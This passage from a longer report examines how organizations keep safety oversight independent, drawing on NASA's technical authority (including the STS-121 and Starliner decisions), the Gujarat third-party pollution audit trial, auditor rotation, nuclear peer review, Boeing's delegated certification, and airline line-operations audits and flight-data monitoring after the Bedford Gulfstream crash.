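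| Who can overrule it | Nobody else may waive a standard | Headquarters | Ultimately the Administrator |
| Main weakness | NASA would have to build and staff it | Few people, and resistance inside NASA | Centers also want work from the programs |

The change had advantages. Engineers who work on the hardware every day know more about it than an outside warrant holder with a few trusted agents, and a center director has enough rank to argue with a program manager. Ownership of a requirement no longer depended on one person. Safety and medical staff gained their own formal authority, including the power to grant or refuse waivers of safety requirements.

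Relying on center directors reduced the technical authority's distance from the programs. A center director is responsible for sound engineering but also for keeping the center's staff employed, and the programs provide much of that employment. In November 2005, the NASA Office of Inspector General warned in *NASA's Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* that a technical authority that relied on center directors for its independence might not be what the Board had envisioned. The Inspector General wrote that it would work only if center directors adhered strictly to their institutional duties and avoided the informal chains of command that had preceded the loss of Columbia. That condition depends on how individuals behave under pressure, which a structural remedy is supposed to make less important.

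NASA kept the reason for the authority in its training. The slides in *Technical Authority Process* refer to cases in the agency's history where production pressure reduced attention to safety.

### The dissent over Discovery in 2006

The new arrangement had its first serious test in June 2006, as NASA prepared Discovery for STS-121, the second flight after Columbia. Foam had come off the tank again on the first flight, and NASA had grounded the fleet for most of a year. Engineers removed the largest piece of suspect foam but left smaller pieces, called ice-frost ramps, that covered brackets along the tank. Redesigning the ramps would have taken months.

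At the Flight Readiness Review, Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the chief of safety and mission assurance, recommended against launching. SpaceNews had identified Scolese the year before as the head of the Independent Technical Authority. Griffin listened to them but decided to launch. He reasoned that the foam threatened the vehicle more than the crew, because the astronauts could shelter aboard the space station if inspection showed damage. He also reasoned that further delay would leave less time for the remaining flights before the shuttle's retirement in 2010. Scolese and O'Connor put their "no-go" positions on record but did not try to block the flight, because they accepted the argument about the crew. Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely.

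Like the shuttle's earlier record, one safe landing is very little evidence of who was right. Griffin also could not freely reuse his argument. The Return to Flight Task Group had judged the plan to shelter a crew on the station workable, but NASA had planned it only for the first two flights, and the group expected that using it would end the shuttle program.

The 2006 episode shows that the authority guaranteed dissent would be heard, recorded and answered, but could not stop a launch that the Administrator wanted. On the eve of the Challenger launch, the engineers' objection never reached the top officials deciding whether to launch. In 2006, the person responsible for the launch heard the objection from the agency's two most senior technical officials, whose posts and budgets the program could not easily take away, and he had to give his reasons.

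This arrangement can be defended, because someone has to weigh one risk against another and the Administrator is senior to both sides, as a good route of appeal requires. But Griffin was also responsible for the schedule he cited. An appeal protects less when the person deciding it is under production pressure himself, and NASA has nobody senior to the Administrator who could decide it instead.

### A simulation of the authority

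While NASA was redesigning its technical authority, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to predict whether it would last. In *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture*, Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005) argued that the protections introduced after Challenger had slowly degraded because the pressures on the agency stayed the same. They wanted a model that would show such a decline as it happened, since people inside an organization find it hard to see.

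Their method, system dynamics, represents an organization as quantities that accumulate ("stocks") and the rates at which they change ("flows"). Suppose that one person in a group of 100 knows a piece of news, and that the number who learn it per hour equals the number who know times the number who don't, divided by 100. The rate starts at about one person per hour (1 × 99 ÷ 100), rises to 25 when half the group knows, and then falls. This pattern arises without any change outside the group, from a reinforcing loop, in which people who hear the news tell others, and a balancing loop, in which fewer people remain to be told. Delays between cause and effect make such systems harder to understand and control.

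The group applied the same tools to the loss of Columbia. In its model, a high launch rate raises outside expectations, which add to the pressure for more launches. That pressure and budget cuts reduce the effort spent on safety. Fixing problems also makes people complacent, which reduces the effort further. Because accidents usually come long after the cuts, managers conclude in the meantime that the cuts did no harm and make more. According to *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis for NASA's Constellation* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007), one way to break the loop is to have someone outside the program enforce the standards, so that schedule and budget pressures cannot erode them.

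The group then analyzed NASA's March 2005 plan for the technical authority much as an engineer would analyze a machine. It defined the hazard as poor engineering and management decisions that lead to an accident, listed what the organization had to do to prevent them, and traced each requirement to whoever was responsible for it. The group found gaps, and overlaps where two officials might conflict or each leave a task to the other. A more detailed search found 250 risks, which the group sorted into immediate concerns, longer-term concerns and those that ordinary processes could handle.

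Only some of these risks involved the authority approving something unsafe. An authority can also be so cautious that it undermines the agency's goals, or so slow that its decisions come too late to matter, and it loses support either way. Or it can make good decisions that don't affect what the engineers build.

To see how such an authority might behave over years, the researchers added it to their shuttle model and ran the model 200 times. In each run, they randomly varied the inputs describing the authority by up to 30 percent above or below their best estimates (a Monte Carlo analysis) and placed a safety incident or accident near the end. They combined the authority's effectiveness and credibility into a single indicator and tracked it through each run.

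The runs fell into two groups. In more than 75 percent of them, the authority quickly became effective and kept risk low for a long time. In the rest, its effectiveness rose quickly and then collapsed, while risk climbed and serious incidents and accidents became frequent. Because effectiveness rose rapidly at first in both groups, an evaluator who looked only at the first phase could not have told a lasting authority from one that would later collapse.

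The collapse can be understood as a reinforcing loop working in reverse. An authority that is too slow or too strict loses support, and its decisions then have less influence on the design. More problems get through, so people trust it less. The warning signs would therefore be long delays in decisions, increasing complaints that the authority obstructs the mission, and good advice that doesn't change designs. Overloading the authority could cause delays even if no one intended to weaken it.

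Dulac and colleagues also looked for measures that would reveal the decline by comparing simulated risk with the backlog of waivers and the number of incidents under investigation. The number of incidents rose along with the risk, so it confirms trouble but gives little advance warning. A growing backlog of waivers is a plausible sign that the authority is granting them faster than engineers can fix the underlying problems. NASA could easily count the backlog, but the external tank project had already shown how to keep the count down without meeting any more requirements. Anyone who uses the measure should also count open items recorded under other names.

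The figure of 75 percent is a simulated result that depends on the researchers' equations and the range of values they fed in. It is not the probability that NASA's authority would succeed. With 200 runs, chance could move the percentage by about six points either way, but the model itself is a larger source of uncertainty. Much of it rests on the researchers' experience with NASA, informal interviews, accident reports and books about the agency. If it assumes that an effective authority reduces risk, its output cannot serve as evidence that one does. The group acknowledged that NASA was changing so quickly that a model based on the March 2005 plan already needed updating, and the warrants it simulated were soon gone.

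Its later work for NASA's exploration program had the same limits but drew on interviews with 44 employees. In that model, giving safety staff more influence over decisions greatly improved safety but slightly raised cost and lengthened the schedule. Enforcing the schedule very aggressively changed the completion date by less than two percent and harmed safety much more. These results suggest where an authority's benefits might outweigh the added cost and time, but nobody has tested them by comparing real programs.

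### Starliner and the two readings of it

The best recent test of NASA's technical authority was the first crewed flight of Starliner, a capsule owned by Boeing. In June 2024 it carried two astronauts to the space station. Helium leaked from the propulsion system, and several thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station. The crew docked safely, and engineers at NASA and Boeing spent the summer arguing about whether the thrusters could be trusted for the return. In August NASA decided to bring the capsule back empty. It landed without serious trouble in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

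NASA released its investigation report in February 2026. The investigators found that technical authorities had felt undervalued or ignored until the agency's governance process intervened.

One can read this as a success. NASA had spent years and a great deal of money to have two companies able to carry crews, and Boeing believed that its capsule could return with the astronauts aboard. The technical staff still had a formal route to people who could decide against the program, and NASA chose the more cautious option. The engineers who asked for images during Columbia's last flight had no working route of this kind.

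The other reading is that the authority failed for most of the episode and senior officials rescued it, an outcome Harold Gehman had warned against in 2003. If technical authorities depend on such help, the program's view will usually prevail on the many smaller decisions that never reach the top. Some of those decisions came before the launch. Starliner's thrusters had also malfunctioned on an uncrewed test in 2022, and NASA then flew a crew without fully understanding the problem.

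Both readings are partly right, because they concern different stages. The final decision is good evidence that the governance process could still overrule a program under pressure. The earlier treatment of the technical authorities suggests that their everyday influence was weak. But feelings recalled after a troubled mission are weaker evidence than a dated record of objections and replies. A count of how many of the technical authorities' objections changed a decision before August 2024 would also be useful.

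NASA was also lucky to have another capsule available, so the cautious choice was expensive and embarrassing but did not strand the crew. In 2006 the alternative to launching was a delay of several months, and the Administrator declined it. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the suspicion that technical dissent is most likely to succeed when the agency has a tolerable alternative. The empty capsule's safe landing does not prove that the caution was unnecessary, just as Discovery's safe landing did not prove Griffin right.

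### The safety panel's warnings and NASA's response

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that advises NASA and Congress, raised three issues in its 2025 report that could affect the technical authority's ability to keep working.

Over this period, NASA relied increasingly on service contracts. When NASA owned the shuttle, its engineers set detailed requirements and could demand the data behind any part. Under a service contract, NASA buys a ride on a vehicle that a company designs and owns. A technical authority can still refuse to certify the vehicle, but it may have only the hardware data that the contract entitles it to. Refusing late in the process is also costly, so the power is hard to use. An agency that buys services therefore needs the original contract to give it access to test data and design changes.

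The panel also raised the loss of staff. About 4,000 people, roughly a fifth of NASA's civil servants, took offers to leave in 2025. The center-based authority depends more on experienced engineers in the centers than the warrant system did, because it has no separate body to fall back on. In a simulation by Dulac and colleagues, a higher ratio of civil servants to support contractors made the finished spacecraft safer. This simulated result agrees with what the Board had found at NASA before the loss of Columbia.

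Third, NASA failed to declare a mishap while Starliner was in trouble. Under NASA's rules, a mishap declaration starts a formal investigation outside the program's control. Without that declaration, the program could keep treating the thruster failures as anomalies to resolve during the mission, much as the shuttle program had treated foam strikes.

NASA changed its position in February 2026, when it released the investigation. Administrator Jared Isaacman declared the flight a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category, and acknowledged that the wish to have two crew carriers had influenced engineering and operational decisions. The declaration corrected the classification of one flight, but it came about twenty months after the thrusters failed. That delay shows the problem with leaving the judgment to people with a stake in the program.

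## Choosing outside reviewers and rotating them

Outside reviewers are meant to give a technical authority a second account of the facts, in addition to the program's. How much they add depends less on their number than on whether they miss the same errors as the people they check.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose that each of two reviewers misses a share q of the errors, and that their misses have correlation r. If r is 0, knowing what one reviewer missed does not help predict what the other missed. If r is 1, they always miss the same errors. The share that both miss is

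q² + r·q(1 − q)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from the correlation. If each reviewer misses 20 percent of errors, both miss 4 percent at r = 0 and 12 percent at r = 0.5. At r = 1 both miss the full 20 percent, so the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

Hiring more reviewers of the same kind helps very little. A correlation of 0.5 could arise if about 11 percent of errors fell in a blind spot shared by the whole team and each member missed 10 percent of the rest. Adding a third reviewer from that team would cut the share of errors missed only from 12 percent to 11.2 percent, and adding more could never bring it below 11 percent. Replacing the second reviewer with a much weaker outsider, who misses 40 percent of errors but does so independently of the first reviewer, would cut it to 8 percent.

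Payment, information and habit all affect the correlation. Reviewers paid by the same client have the same reason to leave out bad news, and an error that a reviewer finds but doesn't report counts as missed. Reviewers who see only the project's charts will miss whatever the charts omit, and reviewers who have known a plant for years may overlook the same faults its staff no longer notice. The formula applies to a colleague who double-checks a task and to an outside evaluator of an AI developer. Organizations can rarely measure r, because they don't know which errors everyone missed.

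### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence on payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator since 1996. An auditor visits in three seasons and measures pollutants in the plant's air emissions and wastewater. Under the original system, the plant chose and paid the auditor. Working with the regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

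The old system had strict rules. Audit teams needed recertification every two years and could lose their certification for false reports, and their firms could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research network behind the trial. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

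The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to accept them.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen but not where or when.
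- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Auditors had also reported that 73 percent of the plants were just under the limit, but the colleges found only 19 percent there. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

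The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms working under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at plants under the new one, so better auditors cannot explain the whole difference. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still placed 39 percent of particulate readings just below the limit, while the back-checks found 14 percent there.

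Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. This result is less certain than the one on reporting. The reduction was clear only for water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few comparison plants with extreme readings also account for part of the difference, which fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top one percent of readings. But they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had a record of violations.

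Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of the plants in the year before the trial. Honest audits would probably have changed less if the regulator had never acted on them.

The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests a separate effect, but nobody randomized that step. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, if plants can still choose their auditors, back-checks give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately, because a reputation for leniency still wins business.

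Gujarat later modified its audit scheme, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), but India's national audit rules of 2025 do not mention conflicts of interest arising from payment. They do allow random assignment, which Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* attributes to the Gujarat evidence. The reform may be harder to introduce elsewhere. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the findings had an effect partly because courts already supervised pollution control in Gujarat and because industry and auditors agreed that the old system was failing.

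### How often to rotate reviewers

Gujarat's three-year limit did not keep auditors honest, because the plant also chose the next auditor. Rotation can weaken habits and personal ties, but it does not remove a financial conflict of interest.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one auditing company. Comparing audits of the same factory, they found that teams recorded 4 percent fewer violations when a member had audited it before. Teams also recorded 8 percent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand buying the goods paid.

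Both effects are small, and there were no back-checks to show how many violations actually existed. The researchers allowed for the general decline in violations from one audit to the next. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so returning auditors are unlikely to have been sent to factories because those factories were improving.

Training and experience also matter. Each additional course completed by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more recorded violations per audit, so two courses roughly offset the drop of 0.3 when an auditor returned. Recorded violations also rose with years of service, though at a slowing rate. A company that replaced a well-trained returning auditor with a novice could therefore end up with audits that record fewer violations.

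Financial auditing has the same trade-off. The United States requires the partner who leads a company's audit to change every five years. It has never required companies to change audit firms, although three former heads of the securities regulator supported the idea in 2002. Since 2016, the European Union has generally required listed companies, banks and insurers to change firms after ten years, though extensions are possible.

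The research on changing audit firms is mixed. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud was more common in the first three years of an auditor's tenure. But most companies in such data changed auditors by choice, and a company planning fraud may look for a new auditor. Italy offers a better test because it required listed companies to change firms every nine years. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that incoming firms there spent about 17 percent more hours than normal on the first audit, but the quality of reported earnings was still lower in the first three years than later. The new auditors had to learn the company's systems and weak points from scratch.

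Changing only the lead partner keeps more of that knowledge. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), a study of Chinese companies by Lennox, Wu and Zhang, found that auditors required more corrections in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first year. The increase in the last year suggests that partners take more care when they know someone else will soon see their work. These studies rely on indirect measures of audit quality, but together they support rotating individuals more often than firms.

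### Peer review of nuclear plants

US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. A team of roughly 20 people, some borrowed from other utilities, studies the plant's performance data. The team then spends about two weeks on site, watching operators and maintenance crews, interviewing staff and discussing what it sees with the people responsible. At the end, the team tells the company's chief executive what the plant's strengths are and what needs improvement.

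INPO also grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the grade, but the other chief executives learn about poor performers at a private annual meeting, which Joseph Rees described in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the industry's shared exposure. If one reactor has a serious accident, US law can require the owners of all the others to contribute more than $100 million per reactor toward the damages. Utilities also share property losses through a mutual insurer, which requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. Reviewers from other companies therefore have a financial reason to report problems, although they may also hope for gentle treatment when their own plant is reviewed.

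The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extended peer review to other countries after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and its reports are confidential too. Before the 2011 accident at Fukushima, its reviews concentrated on how people operated a plant and largely left out the design, so even an excellent review team had little reason to ask whether the sea wall was high enough. After the accident, WANO's members agreed to add aspects of design and emergency preparedness and to hold reviews every four years instead of every six.

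The US industry improved under INPO. Reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 percent from the early 2000s. Over the same two decades, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor to fewer than one. INPO probably contributed, since it spread good practice and put pressure on weak performers, but every US nuclear utility joined, so there is no comparison group. The regulator also tightened its rules and inspections after Three Mile Island, and operators got better simulators. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) attributes part of the later gain in output to deregulation and to companies buying up plants.

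Peer review has missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years, and INPO's teams and the government's resident inspectors had both been at the plant during that time. INPO keeps its grades secret, so outside researchers can't test whether low grades predict trouble.

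### Boeing employees as the regulator's reviewers

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but US law lets it delegate much of that work to the manufacturer's employees. The Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in 2020 that the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing by November 2016.

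The FAA once appointed such representatives itself and dealt with them directly. Under the system in force for the MAX, Boeing selected and managed about 1,500 representatives, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure.

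The Committee also described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several of the representatives later learned of the session, but none told the FAA. Some of the people doing the second review thus had the right information, but they worked for the company under review.

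In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve each new representative and penalizes companies that interfere with the representatives' work. The FAA must also examine new safety-critical design features itself before it can delegate them. In 2024, an expert panel required by the same law found that Boeing's reorganization had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings.

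The FAA had also stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. In September 2025, it allowed Boeing to resume issuing them in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the others. This lets the FAA test the delegated checks. If its inspectors consistently find more defects than Boeing's staff do, the delegated checks are missing some.

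### NASA's Standing Review Boards

Each large NASA project has a Standing Review Board, typically 12 to 16 experts from outside the project who assess its design, cost, schedule and risks at major milestones. The boards only advise. A central office managed the boards until 2015, when NASA closed it and gave the work to its mission directorates, the divisions that run the projects. This let the directorates "grade their own homework", according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Standing Review Board Practices* (2025). In 2022 NASA gave a new official the job of supporting the boards. The official had a staff of four and two people on loan, but no power to enforce the procedures.

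The auditors examined 72 reviews at 30 programs and projects, which they selected by judgment, not at random. In 29 reviews, the board did not complete its first summary of findings on time, and in 53 the records were too poor to show whether the project had delivered its data on time. NASA also couldn't produce many of the records needed to show that someone had checked board members for conflicts of interest.

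In a survey by the auditors, 5 of 23 board chairs and 12 of 109 members said they had felt pressure to change scores or recommendations. These are minorities in a small survey, but such pressure can undo an otherwise independent review. Of 137 respondents, 100 thought that boards had identified a significant problem that a project had overlooked or played down, though many of them were judging their own work.

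Two NASA projects show different weaknesses in review boards. In February 2022, the board for the satellite-refueling mission OSAM-1 concluded that the design met all the review criteria, although it called the schedule aggressive. Two months later NASA raised its cost commitment from $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion, and in 2024 it canceled the project. The board for the asteroid mission Psyche correctly named the schedule as the largest risk, but the project still missed its 2022 launch date. Identifying a problem is not enough if nobody outside the project has to confirm that it has been fixed. The auditors concluded that projects should not be able to close a board's technical requests on their own.

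NASA accepted 11 of the 12 recommendations, with completion dates in March and July 2026. It agreed only in part to the most important one, which called for stronger central oversight, and declined to expand the official's role. The directorates therefore remained in charge of reviewing their own projects.

### Selection, payment, tenure, access and publication

The organization under review should not choose its reviewers. A random draw works where many people can do the job, as in Gujarat. In a field with few experts, a body above the project can appoint the reviewers and let the project object in writing to a specific conflict of interest. Whoever appoints them should pick people with different employers and backgrounds, so they are less likely to share a blind spot. NASA's preference for its own civil servants works against this variety. Six of 30 chairs and review managers also told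 the NASA Office of Inspector General that they had felt inappropriate or excessive pressure over whom to select.

Reviewers should be paid from a pool that the reviewed organization does not control. The organization can contribute to the pool, provided that its contribution does not depend on the findings. The fee also has to cover the real cost of the work, which can make honest review much more expensive. In Gujarat, honest review cost nearly twice the old price. A price below the cost of the required tests strongly suggests that the review is nominal.

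Staggered terms are a reasonable compromise on tenure. If a team of six replaces two members each year, everyone serves three years and four members always know the site. Departing members can spend their last review working alongside their replacements. On projects that last a decade or more, some members may still leave unexpectedly, so the review body should also keep its own files.

Besides raw data and the means to test it, reviewers need enough time. Under NASA's guidance, projects should share cost and schedule data 100, 60 and 20 days before a review, but 59 of 125 survey respondents said that missing or late information had harmed the quality of a review. Some had worked through weekends and holidays to catch up. A better rule would be to start the review period only when the data are complete, so that a late delivery delays the project instead of shortening the review.

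INPO's secrecy makes it easier for staff to admit problems, but the public has to trust that the industry acts on them. A workable compromise is to keep interview notes confidential and publish the findings, the organization's reply and the date on which the reviewers accepted each correction. The reviewers should send their report to the decision-maker and the project at the same time, so that the project can't soften it first, and the project should reply in a separate document. Managers will probably be more guarded with reviewers whose findings become public, so access to raw data becomes more important.

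## Observing normal work to find drift before an accident

Outside reviewers mostly see documents, interviews and prepared presentations, but drift happens in ordinary work. Normal-operations monitoring means systematically watching or recording that work while results are still good. Airlines do this mainly by putting observers in the cockpit and by analyzing the data that aircraft record on every flight.

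Airlines' incident reports and simulator tests miss drift. Pilots seldom report a shortcut that their whole group uses, because they no longer see it as an incident, according to *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. Simulator tests don't reveal the shortcut either, because crews there follow the written procedures and have no schedule to keep.

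### How a Line Operations Safety Audit works

Line operation safety audits began in 1994, when Delta Air Lines asked researchers at the University of Texas whether its pilots used their teamwork training on ordinary flights. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) reports that the researchers and the airline observed more than 450 flights in three months. Continental Airlines ran the first audit in the present form in 1996.

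Before an audit starts, management and the pilots' association sign an agreement that nobody will use the observations to discipline a pilot. Observers do not write down names, dates or flight numbers, and any crew can refuse an observer. Klinect and colleagues recommend suspending the audit if many crews refuse, because this means that pilots do not trust it.

Management and the association then each draw up a list of possible observers, and the airline invites the people who appear on both. Most are its own line pilots, with a few outsiders who have worked on audits elsewhere. They train for about five days, including two days of trial observations and a final session to make sure they code events the same way. The airline could learn how many errors all of them miss only by testing them on flights with known faults, because the final session checks only whether they agree. For a large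 fleet, ICAO suggests observing about 50 randomly chosen crews, and treats fewer than 25 as a set of case studies.

During the flight, the observer sits behind the pilots, takes brief notes and speaks up only about a safety concern. In a quiet period, the observer asks the crew what they would change about training and procedures. Writing up one flight can take three to four hours.

The observer codes each event as a threat, which comes from outside the crew, or as an error by the crew. For example, a captain steering around a thunderstorm (a threat) might set the wrong altitude in the autopilot (an error). If the first officer notices and corrects the setting, the crew has "trapped" the error and it has no consequence. If neither pilot notices and the aircraft climbs past its assigned altitude, the observer records a failure to respond and an "undesired aircraft state".

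The form has five categories of error: deliberate noncompliance, mistakes in carrying out a procedure, miscommunication, lack of skill or knowledge, and risky decisions that no rule covers. Forgetting a step counts as a procedural mistake. Distinguishing forgetting from deliberate noncompliance matters most for drift, because a crew that forgets a step may need a better reminder, while a crew that skips it on purpose has stopped believing in it or finds it gets in the way. But this is one of the harder judgments to make consistently, because the observer has to infer the crew's intention.

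Next, three to five people from different parts of the airline check the coded errors against its written procedures. They delete any that violate no procedure, such as a missing callout that none requires. This cleaning makes it harder for managers to dismiss unwelcome results. It also means the audit measures the gap between practice and the manual, but cannot by itself show which should change.

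Finally, the analysts turn the most frequent problems into a short list of targets. The airline's own experts decide what to do about them and report back to the pilots. The airline repeats the audit after two or three years to see whether the problems are still as frequent.

### What airlines found

ICAO reports results from one pioneering airline, very probably Continental, for 1996 to 1998. Observers recorded errors on 74 percent of 100 flights, with an average of two per flight, and 85 percent of the errors had no consequence. In the first audit, crews caught only 15 percent of their errors, so most errors must have had no consequence even though nobody caught them. Pilots with that experience could easily conclude that some steps do not matter.

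The airline set up committees on its two main problems, checklists and unstable approaches, in which an aircraft nears the runway outside the limits set for a safe landing. It revised the checklists, replaced the ideal of a "perfect approach" with explicit tolerances, and trained crews to catch errors. By 1998 crews caught 55 percent of their errors. Checklist errors fell from 25 to 15 percent, and unstable approaches fell from 34.2 to 13.1 percent, although the second audit used stricter criteria for them. A Continental manager quoted by Klinect and colleagues said a further audit there in 2000 found 70 percent fewer nonconforming approaches than in 1996.

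These are before-and-after comparisons without a control group. Klinect and colleagues, who reported them, had an interest in the method because they developed it and run an organization that provides it to airlines. With only 100 flights in the totals, the change in checklist errors could partly be chance. The drop in unstable approaches is more convincing because the airline's recorded flight data, which did not depend on an observer, showed a similar decline.

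In later audits, observers saw at least one deliberate departure from procedure on 49 percent of more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013. The US National Transportation Safety Board cites these figures in its accident report *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015). *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)*, an undated reference article, describes the extent of the audits' continued use as unknown.

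### Flight-data monitoring

Many aircraft carry a quick access recorder, which copies the data sent to the crash-protected flight recorder onto a removable card. In flight-data monitoring, also called flight operational quality assurance (FOQA), software searches these data for departures from set limits, such as an approach flown too fast, and analysts look for patterns across flights. Monitoring can cover every flight, and pilots are unlikely to fly differently for months just because they are being monitored.

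The recorder shows what the aircraft did but not why. If a crew skips a check, the data do not show whether they forgot it, were in a hurry or thought it pointless. If a pilot moves the controls through their full range, the data look the same whether or not the pilot paid attention to the result. Steps that no sensor detects are not recorded. ICAO therefore advises airlines to combine the data with pilots' reports.

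An observer can hear the crew's conversation and ask about their reasons, but may also change what they do. Klinect and colleagues worry that pilots who distrust an audit will "fake good performance", and even a trusting crew may take more care with a stranger in the cockpit. The 49 percent figure is therefore more likely too low than too high. An airline that can afford both methods can use recorders to find out how often crews omit a step and observers to find out why.

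### The crash at Bedford

On the night of May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet tried to take off from Hanscom Field in Bedford, Massachusetts, with its flight controls locked. It ran off the runway into a ravine and burned, killing the two pilots, a flight attendant and four passengers.

The G-IV has a gust lock, which holds the elevators, ailerons and rudder still to protect them from wind while the aircraft is parked. One checklist includes releasing the lock before starting the engines. Another, used just after the engines start, includes moving each control through its full range, which would reveal a lock still in place. The crew did neither. The voice recorder picked up no mention of a checklist in the eleven minutes between boarding and reaching the runway.

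As the takeoff began, the lock kept the flying pilot from pushing the throttles as far forward as usual. He engaged the automatic throttle, which added some power, and remarked that he could not push them any further by hand. The other pilot did not answer, but kept calling out the speeds and then told him to raise the nose. One second later, the flying pilot said the lock was on, and he repeated it six times in the next 13 seconds.

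One of the pilots then cut hydraulic pressure to the controls, a trick that some G-IV crews used to free a stuck lock on the ground. The trick didn't work at about 150 knots because of the force of the air on the elevator. According to the NTSB, the crew could still have stopped on the pavement if they had braked and cut power together within about 11 seconds of the first remark about the lock. They began braking after 10 seconds but took another four to pull back the throttles, and the aircraft left the runway at 151 knots.

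A second defence had failed. Gulfstream had designed the lock to restrict the throttles to 6 degrees of travel, too little for the aircraft to gain much speed. Investigators found that the throttles on nine other G-IVs could move 18 to 24 degrees. The FAA had accepted the design after a review of engineering drawings, and nobody had tested whether the mechanism worked.

The quick access recorder showed how the crew normally flew. It held data from 176 takeoffs over nine months, including the last, all by the same two pilots. They made a complete control check before two of these takeoffs and a partial check before 16. Before 157 of the 175 earlier takeoffs, they did not move any of the three controls through its full range. The NTSB concluded that the omission was habitual and intentional.

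The company that employed the pilots had one aircraft and three staff. Its manual required crews to complete every checklist and threatened dismissal for willful violations, but the chief pilot, who was responsible for enforcing it, was one of the two pilots. An outside auditor had passed the company in 2010 and again in 2012, the second time at a level meant to show that its safety management was effective. No flight was scheduled during the 2012 audit, so instead of watching one, the auditor relied on the pilots' annual simulator checks as evidence that they used checklists properly. The recorder was storing evidence of the omission on almost every flight, but nobody looked at it because the company had no flight-data monitoring program.

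The NTSB acknowledged that an auditor in the cockpit might not have seen how much the crew normally left out. A contract pilot who had flown with one of the men a few years earlier recalled him making a complete control check every time. Either he began skipping the check later or he behaved differently with an outsider.

The investigators explained the habit as procedural drift. A check that never finds anything comes to seem unimportant, and two people who fly almost only with each other can drop it without anyone objecting. Large airlines have some natural protection because their pilots keep flying with new colleagues and have to rely on the standard procedure to work together.

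### How common the omission was

Nobody knew how often other business crews skipped the check, so the NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out. The NBAA collected anonymous recorder data from 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. It counted a check as complete only if the crew had moved every required control fully in both directions, allowing for sensor error.

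NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) reported that crews made only a partial check before 15.62 percent of flights and no valid check before 2.03 percent, so 17.66 percent did not comply. The true rate in business aviation may be higher, because only about 1 percent of operators had a flight-data monitoring program at the time, and those operators were probably more careful than most.

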